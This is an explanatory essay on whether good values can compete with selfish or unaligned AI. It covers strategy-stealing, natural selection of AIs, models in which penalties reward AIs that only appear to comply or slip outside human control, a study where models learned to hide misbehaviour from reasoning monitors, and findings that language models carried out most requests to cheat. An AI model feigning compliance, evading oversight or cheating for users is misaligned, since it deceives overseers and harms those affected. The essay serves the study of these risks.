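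Christiano was unsure how serious threats were, but thought they might matter a great deal. He thought recklessness mattered less, because it seemed much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Fewer people want to cause extinction than are reckless, but he didn't think the difference was large enough to change his conclusion. He added that this was a fact about current technology and that he could easily be wrong.

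Unaligned AIs might also cooperate more easily than humans do. Two AIs with explicit goals could agree on an exact compromise and pool everything they own, while people who haven't decided what they want would find it hard to write such a contract. Christiano thinks this problem has adequate solutions. For example, ninety-nine groups could pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of them, which would leave each group's expected influence unchanged. They could also share the proceeds of a joint project, or vote to forbid certain uses. These arrangements work best among people who trust one another not to do something terrible if they win.

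### Spending on the present

People also care about many things besides the distant future. Suppose the AI spends all of its 1% on influencing the future, while humans spend a tenth of their 99% on this and the rest on living well. The AI then contributes 1 unit and the humans 9.9, so the AI has 1/10.9 of the influence, or about 9%, which is about nine times its original 1% share.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. That is true if people spend most of their wealth once and invest the rest as carefully as the AI does, but the advantage would compound if they kept spending most of their income. Suppose everyone earns 3% per period, the AI reinvests all of it, and humans reinvest a tenth. Human wealth then grows by 0.3% per period, and a human share of 99% would fall to 50% in about 173 periods. Christiano suggests that a majority could tax savers. In this example, a 90% tax on the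 AI's gains would cut its growth to 0.3% and stop the decline.

Christiano's more general answer is to consider only how well people's long-term wishes are met. On this view, someone who cares little about the distant future has little influence on it and no reason to complain. Wei Dai, who had questioned Hanson's model in 1998, called this too glib in a comment on the post. He argued that people might conclude after more thought that they should have cared much more about the long term, and by then they would have lost much of what the universe could have offered. Christiano replied that he did worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, because AI would give them new ways to spoil it.

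### An AI that defers to its user

Dai thought this was one case of a wider problem. In his alignment work, Christiano aimed for corrigible AIs, which roughly means AIs that let people correct them and keep people in control. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also follow them when they are mistaken. An unaligned AI has no such user to hold it back and can plan directly for its goal.

Dai illustrated the point with chess. Suppose you are playing a superhuman opponent and have an equally strong AI to help you, but you insist on choosing what to aim for. You may realise that your opponent is getting better positions but not know which positions you should aim for. You can catch up only by telling your AI to win without your direction, which means you are no longer playing the game yourself.

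Christiano replied that the user's instructions could be very broad. The user might ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the company, or simply to acquire influence for later use, rather than order it to start a car company because car companies are said to be profitable. The AI could then look for strategies just as an unaligned AI would, without first watching a rival. If the user would expect a rival's resources to be more useful than the ones the AI was gathering, the AI would serve the user better by gathering the rival's kind instead.

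Dai objected that Christiano's earlier proposals described AIs with much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow proposals described steps in training an AI, and that the finished system would serve the preferences its user would have on reflection. They did not agree, and Christiano stopped for lack of time.

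His answer is convincing for resources that almost anyone can use, such as money and computing power. A user can leave the investing to an AI and still decide what to buy. His answer is less convincing for decisions that are hard to judge and impossible to reverse, such as whether to start a war or promise part of the galaxy to a rival. The AI may act too late if it waits until its user understands the choice, but otherwise it makes a decision the user may have wanted to make.

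### Scruples, harmful means and time to think

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith added disadvantages that come from good values themselves. The most familiar is a refusal to lie, cheat or steal. Christiano had already said that strong preferences about how to acquire resources would probably break the assumption, unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes a legal version of the same handicap. An AI that defends society against a hostile AI would work for people who are liable for what it does, so it would have to obey the law. The hostile AI could hire people with stolen money and spread to any server it broke into. A security company's AI might have no right to act outside its clients' computers. A police AI could act only after someone had broken the law, and only in its own country.

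The defender would have advantages too. It could openly use money, staff and communication channels, the public might trust it, and the authorities would help it. Which side wins probably depends on how much the hostile AI can achieve before anyone notices. One option considered in the same analysis is giving defensive AIs more freedom, though looser rules could themselves threaten citizens. Refusing to cheat can also help an agent by attracting trading partners.

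Good agents may also object to the harm that a winning strategy causes. Dai suggested in the 2019 discussion that the fastest way to gain resources might involve computations that suffer. Humans who copied this strategy would keep their share of the universe but cause the kind of harm they wanted to prevent. Dai added that a rival might include the suffering on purpose to make its strategy impossible to copy, though Christiano wasn't sure this could work. Carlsmith raised a similar worry about politics, noting that free societies have competed well for about a century, but that this evidence covers few of the possible ways to organise a state, and a more tyrannical system might do better.

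The effort to keep one's values from changing may also be a competitive disadvantage. A civilisation that cares what its descendants want has to test each new generation of minds, while one that doesn't care can skip this work. The careless civilisation may not benefit by its own original standards, because its successors could want something quite different, but those successors still gain an advantage over the careful civilisation.

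Finally, good agents may stop to ask whether they are doing the right thing. A rival that never asks can get ahead, even if it would be horrified by its conduct on reflection. Greenblatt's worry about a race to launch space probes is an example. But such a rival is making a mistake by its own standards, so it might agree to slow down if someone pointed out the mistake and its competitors slowed down too.

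### Why a power-maximiser won't agree to stop

Suppose humans and an AI that wants paperclips are racing to a distant galaxy, and each side burns half of its resources for speed. They arrive together, as they would have if neither had burned anything. An agreement to burn nothing would leave each side with twice as much to spend on what it wants, so both have a reason to sign.

If the rival is a power-maximiser that wants to consume resources anyway, it doesn't regard the burned half as wasted, so it gains nothing from the agreement. Humans could offer it a payment, but it would use the payment to grow faster.

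Setting a good example by refusing to join an arms race may win over a rival who would also prefer peace, and Carlsmith sees real virtue in such a refusal. But if the rival prefers conflict, refusing only makes the peaceful side weaker, and Carlsmith compares it to cooperating with a leopard.

Some bargains are still possible, however. A power-maximiser that thinks ahead would want to avoid a war that left it smaller, so it might agree to a border. It would have no reason to accept a limit on growth, and it would respect the border only while it expected to gain nothing from a war. Such a treaty might protect what its rivals already hold, but it would not stop the power-maximiser from outgrowing them elsewhere.

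### Choosing the rival, and stopping it

Carlsmith conceded that critics of the strategy-stealing assumption have an unfair advantage, because they can choose which rival good values must compete against. It would be astonishing if good values could match every possible rival.

This concession matters most for exotic rivals, such as a pure power-maximiser that can build spaceships, which nobody has yet encountered. Liars, thieves and reckless gamblers are already common, so a critic who worries about competing with them can easily find examples. Carlsmith also argued that if agents gain a small advantage when they start to value money or power for its own sake, competition may make such agents more common even though nobody set out to create them.

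Good agents don't have to match every rival's strategy. Christiano points out that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. For example, a town can stop burglars without committing burglary itself.

Taylor's other theorem in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* shows how large a majority's advantage can be. Suppose each player picks one of 100 colours, and those who pick the most popular colour share the whole prize. The members of a majority can secretly agree on a random colour and all pick it. An outsider has only a 1% chance of guessing that colour, so the majority gets at least 99% of the prize on average, even if it includes barely more than half of the players. This is only one kind of game, and the majority must keep its choice secret, which may be hard because, as Taylor noted, a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse.

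A majority that can agree on rules could tax savers, ban reckless experiments and punish theft. Such rules are much less useful against someone who can destroy everything, because that person can threaten the police too. The majority also has to find its rival and act while it is still strong enough. In the example of the AI that reinvests everything, humans would have about 173 periods before they lost their majority, but an AI secretly preparing an attack might give them no warning.

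## Whether natural selection will act on AI systems, from 2023

Christiano's argument starts with a rival that already has bad values. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition would produce such a rival even if nobody meant to build one. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from the premises that natural selection will strongly influence which AI systems spread and that it tends to favour selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most successful systems will tend to have traits that few people want, such as deceptiveness and a drive for power. Some developers may build unselfish systems, but Hendrycks expects these to lose to selfish ones.

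### From variation to selfishness

The first premise relies on Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems clearly vary, and users keep some and abandon others. Hendrycks points out that the third condition, inheritance, requires only some resemblance between one version and the next, so AI systems can meet it without having children. Engineers who train a new system from scratch still reuse designs and data that worked before. Web browsers changed in a similar way. When users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, Microsoft switched to a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

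Selection can be weak even when the conditions for it are met. Hendrycks notes in lecture slides that its intensity depends on the amount of competition and variation, and he expects plenty of both. He also expects it to be fast, because software could go through a generation in minutes, and so through millions in a human lifetime. Lo and Zhao instead count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one. The number of generations affects how soon selection changes a population, since a 1% advantage takes hundreds of generations to transform one.

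The second premise depends on what Hendrycks means by "selfish", which is behaviour that helps an AI system spread at others' expense, whatever the system's motive, if it has one. Animals can be selfish in the same way. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, and they need no plan to spread their genes. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds the example of an AI that reduces human control by helping people build systems that are more intelligent but less well understood.

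This definition doesn't require guessing what machines want, but it covers very different cases. An AI that replaces a typist by typing better may never deceive anyone. To reach the alarming conclusion, Hendrycks also has to show that selection favours deception and the pursuit of power.

His main reason is that moral restrictions remove options. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. If a safe opportunity to do so comes once every ten periods and adds 1% to its wealth, it will own twice as much as the first after about 700 periods. This assumes that the second AI judges the risks correctly and that nobody prefers to deal with the law-abiding AI.

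Users may also select for bad traits by accident, because they keep the AI that seems most useful. If they reward answers they believe to be true, an AI that repeats their mistakes will do better than one that corrects them. People are also more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to switch off, so one that has become too entangled in their business to remove easily will last longer, whether or not it tries to.

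### Why altruism in nature may not protect humans

Many animals make sacrifices to help others. Vampire bats share blood with companions that haven't fed, and worker ants spend their lives serving a colony without reproducing. Hendrycks accepts that evolution can produce such behaviour, but argues that the mechanisms behind it would mostly lead AIs to help one another.

Reciprocity, for example, works only while the other side can return the favour. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer in return. Humans could have just as little to offer AIs once AIs can do everything better.

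Kin selection favours helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so if the helper loses one offspring, the gene spreads only if the sibling gains more than two. An AI shares far more heritable information with its own copies than with any human. Hendrycks remarks that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

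Selection between groups can also favour altruism, as in Millidge's account of human kindness. But a group of AIs that includes humans will outcompete a group without them only if the humans contribute something. This kind of selection tends to make groups hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but ruthlessly attack outsiders.

Another hope is that more intelligent AIs will reason their way to morality. Hendrycks replies that this requires three things to be true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs that know them will act on them. If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 34%. The second could be false because an AI that wanted to maximise total pleasure might decide to replace humans with machines that could get more pleasure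 from the same resources.

These arguments show that an AI shaped by competition with other AIs would have little evolutionary reason to care for humans, but they leave out the people who decide which AIs to copy.

### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection in the April 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen couldn't see how a purely verbal argument supported such a figure. Both economics and evolutionary biology use formal models of competition, so he asked Hendrycks to produce one that included two simple facts about people.

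People keep and recommend the AIs that please them. Cowen doubted that many would choose ruthless ones, since few employers look for ruthless assistants. People can also use contracts that reward an AI according to its results. Such contracts address what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose work is hard to observe. If the agent cares only about its average payoff and not about risk, the principal can charge a fixed fee and let the agent keep whatever else it earns, which gives the agent a full incentive to work well. If an AI did no work at all, people would stop investing in it, and selection would remove it.

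Cowen claimed only that people would have this influence for a while. A contract can't restrain an AI that can take what it wants without one. His objection is therefore strongest for the near future, while Hendrycks worries mainly about what comes later.

### Breeding and wild selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich examine human choice in much more detail. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have made most dogs friendlier than wolves. People usually kill a dog that attacks them, or at least prevent it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. Hendrycks mentioned the difference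 between natural and artificial selection in an appendix but dismissed it as unimportant to the theory.

Boudry and Friederich describe other differences between AI and wild species, using Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Engineers often make large, deliberate changes, while mutations are mostly small and random. Companies also copy ideas from one another, so AI systems don't form cleanly separate family trees. The most important difference is that people select AIs with some foresight. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market illustrates why this matters, because the same copying process raised accuracy under one payment rule and destroyed it under another.

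Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) argues that even rival states would want weapons that obey them, because a weapon with its own aims might turn on its makers. This is a good reason to expect states to want obedient weapons, but it doesn't show that they will get them.

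The same problem arises in markets, where competition can produce results that no company or customer chose. Hendrycks believes this has already happened in AI. Early chess programs followed rules that engineers could inspect, but developers replaced such systems with more capable ones that they understand far less. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders improved crops for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. They admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potatoes turned out to be poisonous.

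Boudry and Friederich also point to aviation and nuclear power, which became much safer despite competition. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. Nuclear power is weaker evidence that markets produce safety, since Boudry attributes its safety largely to public fear and the strict regulation that followed. Both examples suggest that competition is compatible with safety when customers or regulators can recognise danger and punish companies for it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that this may be harder for AI, which can fail in many more ways than a reactor.

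Darwin noticed a related limit on breeding, writing that "man can act only on external and visible characters". An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this explanation is close to circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. That is a fair reply to stories about scheming machines, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks's point about usefulness. If AIs vary at random and people choose those that look best, they will sometimes choose one that looks better than it is, even if it has no selfish motive.

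Biologists usually distinguish domestic animals from feral ones by whether people control their reproduction. By this standard, AI systems would stop being domesticated if they copied themselves without human supervision. If the copies also varied and competed for computers or money, blind selection could take over. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. It could happen by accident, or because someone deliberately let robots fight for survival. Control can also weaken gradually. House cats, for example, are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates.

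AIs that copy themselves might not evolve blindly, because intelligent ones could plan their own successors. But this offers humans little protection, because the AIs would choose those successors by their own standards.

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on the same question. Boudry welcomed them as allies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), while Lo and Zhao cite their paper to support the claim that AI increasingly meets the conditions for natural selection. These two uses are compatible because AI can meet the conditions whether or not humans do the selecting. Lo and Zhao themselves wrote in November 2026 that humans have considerable influence over which systems get money, computers and users.

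### Machines that make too many machines

If people select AI systems as breeders select animals, the result depends on how well they can judge what they are selecting. Ely and Szentes (2024) built an economic model of this problem in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike in Hendrycks's account, humans and machines in the model don't compete directly. People own the firms and the electricity, and firms use machines to produce goods.

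Each firm has one machine, which lasts for one round. The machine uses electricity to make goods for people and new machines that run the same software. The software sets how many copies, h, the machine makes before it starts on the goods. A machine with h = 1 exactly replaces itself, which is most efficient for consumers. The owner can't change the software but decides how much electricity the machine gets, and can unplug it.

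Suppose each machine has enough electricity to produce three units. An efficient machine makes one copy of itself and two units of goods. A copying error then gives a few machines h = 1.1, so they make 1.1 copies on average and 1.9 units of goods. If nobody can tell the difference, all machines get the same electricity, and the number of faulty machines grows 10% relative to the others in each round. If they start out as one in a thousand, they become as numerous as the others after about 73 rounds. Machines with a higher h can then displace them. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines, and people have no goods to consume.

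If buyers could read the software perfectly, prices could prevent this. Nobody would pay for the faulty machines' copies, so their owners would lose money running them and would shut them down.

Ely and Szentes were most interested in the cases between these extremes, in which buyers see an imperfect measure of how many copies a machine has made. They proved that consumption still falls to zero, however accurate the measure is, because the smallest faults are the hardest to detect. As a fault shrinks, the market's ability to hold it back shrinks faster than the advantage it gives the machine.

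As an invented example, let x be the fraction of extra copies a faulty machine makes, and suppose the market reduces its growth by 100x². A machine with x = 0.1 gains 0.1 and loses 1, so it disappears. A machine with x = 0.001 gains 0.001 and loses only 0.0001, so it spreads. Better monitoring could raise the 100 by any amount, but a small enough fault would still spread.

Cowen discussed an early version in the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and was pleased that there was finally a model. He suggested that rising costs might stop the machines from multiplying, that better contracts might control them, and that faulty machines might take resources from other machines instead of from people.

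The model also leaves out an obvious remedy, which is for firms to keep a verified copy of the original software and regularly reinstall it, much as Shulman's space probes compare stored copies of their instructions. Very small faults also spread slowly. A machine that made 0.1% too many copies would need about 6,900 rounds to go from one in a thousand to half of the population, even if nothing held it back. The result therefore shows that market prices alone can't control such faults when inspection is imperfect, but it doesn't rule out other responses.

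### When helping humans pays

Hendrycks expects AIs to stop cooperating with humans once they no longer need them. Lo and Zhao calculate how much AIs would have to depend on humans to keep cooperating. Their model follows lineages, which are families of AI copies that share software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all the copies in a lineage at once. Such a shock occurs in each generation with probability p.

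In normal times, a copy that helps humans gives up a fraction c of the resources it could have used to multiply. But after a shock, the copies need repairs, and humans prefer to repair those that have helped them. Helping is therefore insurance, and a lineage in which some copies help may grow faster in the long run than one in which none do.

Humans can make mistakes about who helped. They repair a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, where s is more than one half. A repair by humans allows a copy to produce an extra h_H copies after a shock, while the lineage's own ability to recover gives every copy h_A. If humans offer repairs but no other reward, selection favours lineages in which the share of helpful copies is

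f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1).

If the formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, the share is 0 or 1, respectively. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the chance of a shock and falls with the cost of helping. The second term accounts for repairs mistakenly given to unhelpful copies, and the third accounts for the lineage's ability to recover by itself.

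If shocks have a 2% chance and helping carries a 10% penalty, 20% of copies help when their judgement is perfect and the lineage can't recover on its own. The share falls to about 8% when judgement is 90% accurate, and to zero below about 86%. Even with perfect judgement, no copies help once the lineage's own capacity for recovery reaches about a fifth of what humans provide.

Rewards in normal times can achieve much more. If humans give the copies they judge helpful a bonus equal to a fraction B of a copy's normal output, all copies help when (2s − 1)B is at least c. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human judgement in place of relatedness. At 90% accuracy, a bonus of 12.5% is enough when c is 10%. Cowen's point about people keeping the AIs that please them therefore holds in this model, as long as people control something the AIs need and can usually tell which ones are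 helping.

Lo and Zhao show how both conditions can fail. If the number of AIs grows while the human capacity for repairs stays the same, each copy gets less help. A lineage that can grow without humans will eventually stop helping them. It also takes effort to judge AIs, and if everybody benefits equally from the results, people who leave the work to others do better than those who do it. In the model, selection among humans then eliminates the people who judge carefully.

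In this model, an AI population that can't recover without humans can't drive humans to extinction, because it collapses as the human population declines. If the AIs can partly repair themselves, the result may depend on luck. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of shocks, AIs became helpful enough to secure lasting human growth within ten human generations in 52% of cases. More early shocks could help humans by slowing AI population growth.

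### Penalties that reward pretending

People can also deny computers or users to AIs they judge to be acting only for themselves. Lo and Zhao model this with a penalty π, the fraction of its growth that an AI loses if evaluators judge it noncompliant. A penalty of 1 stops the AI from multiplying.

The example leaves out shocks and rewards. Real compliance reduces an AI's growth by 10% (c = 0.10). Evaluators misjudge AIs 10% of the time (ε = 0.10), so they penalise some compliant AIs and miss some non-compliant ones. An AI can instead give up 15% of its growth to appear compliant, or 20% to operate outside human control. In the model, either alternative avoids the penalty completely.

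An AI that ignores the rules openly keeps 1 − 0.9π of its normal growth, because evaluators catch it nine times out of ten. A compliant AI keeps 0.9 × (1 − 0.1π), because it pays for compliance and sometimes receives a penalty by mistake. Compliance beats open disobedience if

0.9 × (1 − 0.1π) > 1 − 0.9π, or π > 0.1/0.81 ≈ 0.123.

It beats the appearance of compliance, which keeps 0.85, if

0.9 × (1 − 0.1π) > 0.85, or π < 0.05/0.09 ≈ 0.556.

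Selection therefore favours real compliance only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. The table shows the fraction of normal growth that each kind of AI keeps.

| Penalty | Ignores the rules | Complies | Appears to comply | Operates outside control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

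Harsh penalties backfire because mistaken punishments fall only on honest AIs. More accurate evaluation would solve this, since real compliance would win even at the maximum penalty if evaluators were wrong only 5% of the time. If they were wrong more than about 27% of the time, no penalty would favour real compliance. Penalties also fail if pretending is no more burdensome than complying.

Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody knows the real costs. But researchers have seen the same pattern in practice. In a 2025 study cited by Lo and Zhao, Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

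Real compliance may also disappear after the restrictions end. If it reduces growth by 5% per generation and humans no longer treat helpful AIs better than others, the ratio of fully compliant AIs to selfish ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations, which could pass within a single human generation.

The decline is slower if humans still favour helpful AIs when making repairs, but it may be harder to notice. In three sets of such simulations, AIs still acted helpfully at least 87% of the time on average during the first human generation after controls ended. Selection was already moving them towards long-run levels of 20%, 38% and 48%, and the 20% level was too low for the human population to survive.

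## What competition does to people, firms and AI developers

Lo and Zhao had to assume how much honest behaviour would disadvantage an AI. Human firms have competed for centuries, so economists can study what happened to honest ones. They still disagree about whether competition makes people behave worse, partly because competition can worsen behaviour without changing anyone's values.

### How rivals make ethics unaffordable

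Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that competition often explains conduct that people blame on greed. He assumes that business owners care about behaving ethically and that ethics is a normal good, which people buy more of as their income rises. When rivals cut costs by unethical means, they also cut prices. Owners who still behave ethically then earn less, which leaves them less able to afford ethical conduct.

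Suppose a factory sells shoes for $20 a pair and spends $18 a pair on making them with adult workers. Hiring children would save $3 a pair, but the owner chooses to make $2 a pair instead of $5. Then rivals hire children and the price falls to $16. The owner now loses $2 on every pair and must hire children or close. The rivals haven't gained much, since they make only $1 a pair. All the owners might welcome a ban that applied to everyone, but customers might not, because they save $4 a pair.

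Bribery shows which vices competition favours. An importer who pays a customs officer $40 to overlook a $100 tariff saves $60 and can undercut honest importers. Neither party has any reason to tell the police. If the officer instead demands $40 on top of the tariff, the importer pays more and has good reason to complain. Competition between importers therefore spreads only the bribe that saves money. Bribes demanded on top of the tariff can still spread through competition for government jobs. In some countries senior officials sell posts to the highest bidder, and honest candidates can't afford them.

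The pressure can also come from investors. During the technology boom around 2000, companies that exaggerated their earnings had higher share prices, so they could raise money cheaply and buy other companies with their shares. A company with honest accounts risked being bought by one of them.

Shleifer doubted that the usual remedies would work well. Shoppers may eventually pay more for shoes made without child labour, but a factory that gives it up before then may go bankrupt. Protests can persuade a company like Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand, but not a supplier that barely breaks even. Governments can ban a practice, but many can't enforce the ban. Shleifer also warned that what a society condemns isn't always harmful, since some poor families would go hungry without child labour.

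Shleifer was nevertheless optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer people pay more for ethical conduct, as customers and through governments that can enforce the law. Their moral views also tend to become more inclusive. This fits the history of child labour, which is much rarer in rich countries. But the argument holds only if the people who care about ethics receive a good part of the new income, and AI might prevent that.

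A later theoretical paper, *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023), is more favourable to markets. It found that intense competition need not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences. One argument for this is that fierce competition shrinks the profit on each sale, so a firm gains less from each customer it wins by cutting corners. The paper makes an exception for non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers, whose standards competition may lower. This exception matters here because the worry about goodness is largely about those who hold themselves to higher standards than their rivals.

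### Mice, markets and repeated temptation

Laboratory experiments can test whether competition changes how individuals behave. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, let participants choose between taking money and saving a mouse's life. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. The experimenters bought and cared for the mice that participants saved.

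When people decided alone, 45.9% let the mouse die for €10. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, which they received only if they agreed to let the mouse die. In this version, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the price of a mouse's life fell much further. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction tends to lower moral values.

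Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, thought the result showed the opposite, if anything. They argued that the supposedly non-market version was more like a real market, where a shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces a fixed price and decides alone. They also found that the share of mice killed was nearly the same in both versions, at 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% when they bargained.

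Falk and Szech argued that the market figure should have been much lower, but their benchmark of 21.1% is too low. It assumes that a deal requires two people who would each accept €10, so that 45.9% of 45.9%, or 21.1%, of the mice should have died. A deal requires only that the two people's minimum prices add up to €20 or less, so someone who would accept €4 can make a deal with someone who wants €15. The right benchmark depends on everybody's minimum price.

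A simpler problem was that people decided once when alone but ten times in the market. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) varied the market setting and the number of decisions separately. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

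| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no difference in a single round, and over ten rounds the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Repetition made a large difference with or without a market. Following the original method, Bartling and colleagues judged people by the lowest price they accepted in any round. In the ten-round version without a market, about 40% of people named the same price every time, and they behaved just like people who decided once. Among the rest, 89.5% accepted 10 francs or less at least once, but only 42.1% did so in every round. Some may have felt that a generous choice in one round entitled them to take the money in another.

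The mouse experiment is therefore poor evidence against markets. The explanation is still relevant to competition, because businesses face the same temptations over and over, and a manager who gives in only once has still sold an unsafe product.

All these results also depend on how the experimenters chose to represent competition and morality. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem in *Competition and moral behavior* by inviting many research teams to design an experiment on the same question. They ran 45 of the designs at once and randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to them. On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations. With that effect, a random person from the competitive groups would behave worse than a random person from the control groups about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

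The effect of competition varied between designs by more than chance can explain. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, so if they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Huber and colleagues found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams rated highest.

This is good evidence that competition doesn't reliably corrupt people who take part in a short experiment. We can't infer much from it about Shleifer's factory owner, because nobody in these experiments went out of business. If honest firms closed, dishonest firms could take over a market even if every individual stayed as honest as before.

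### Letting a machine do the cheating

AI also lets people profit from lying without doing the lying themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. When people made the reports themselves, about 95% were honest.

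Other participants gave the task to a computer program, and more of them asked it to cheat when they could give less precise instructions. When they had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", about 75% asked for honest reports. When they trained the program by choosing a set of example reports, about half chose the honest set. The last group only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15% chose full accuracy.

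When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die game, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked human helpers. Across the die game and a second game about taxes, human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. But language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die game and about 60% in the tax game, where undeclared income meant a smaller donation to the Red Cross.

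The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. In the die game, general reminders about honesty did not stop most of the cheating by three of the four models. An explicit ban on false reports at the end of the user's own instructions worked best, but a dishonest user would leave it out.

In another experiment, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. This suggests that many people might choose ruthless AIs when somebody else bears the loss, although Cowen had doubted that many would. However, the sums were tiny, and the loser was a team of researchers. In the die and tax games, 74% of those who gave instructions said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

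Köbis and colleagues' results suggest how competition might lead firms to deceive customers through AI, though they didn't study competition itself. An owner under pressure from cheaper rivals might never order an employee to deceive customers, but could easily tell an AI to raise profits and not ask how it did so.

### The safety race

AI developers also compete with one another, and their products might be far more dangerous than ordinary consumer goods. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI and how much safety each team would give up to win, assuming every team wants to avoid a disaster.

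Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

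Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own or the other's capability. If both start with complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The extra risk of disaster matters only if that team wins, which happens about half the time, so it lowers the expected payoff by about 0.005. Both teams therefore have an incentive to cut safety.

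As both teams cut safety, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.5, one more percentage point of winning is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, exactly what the extra risk costs. Both teams stop there, and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, each team chooses

s = μ/(en),

where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

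Each team now expects a score of 0.25, but would expect 0.5 if both stayed safe. The race is therefore negative-sum, and an agreement that both sides could enforce would solve it. The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
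| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

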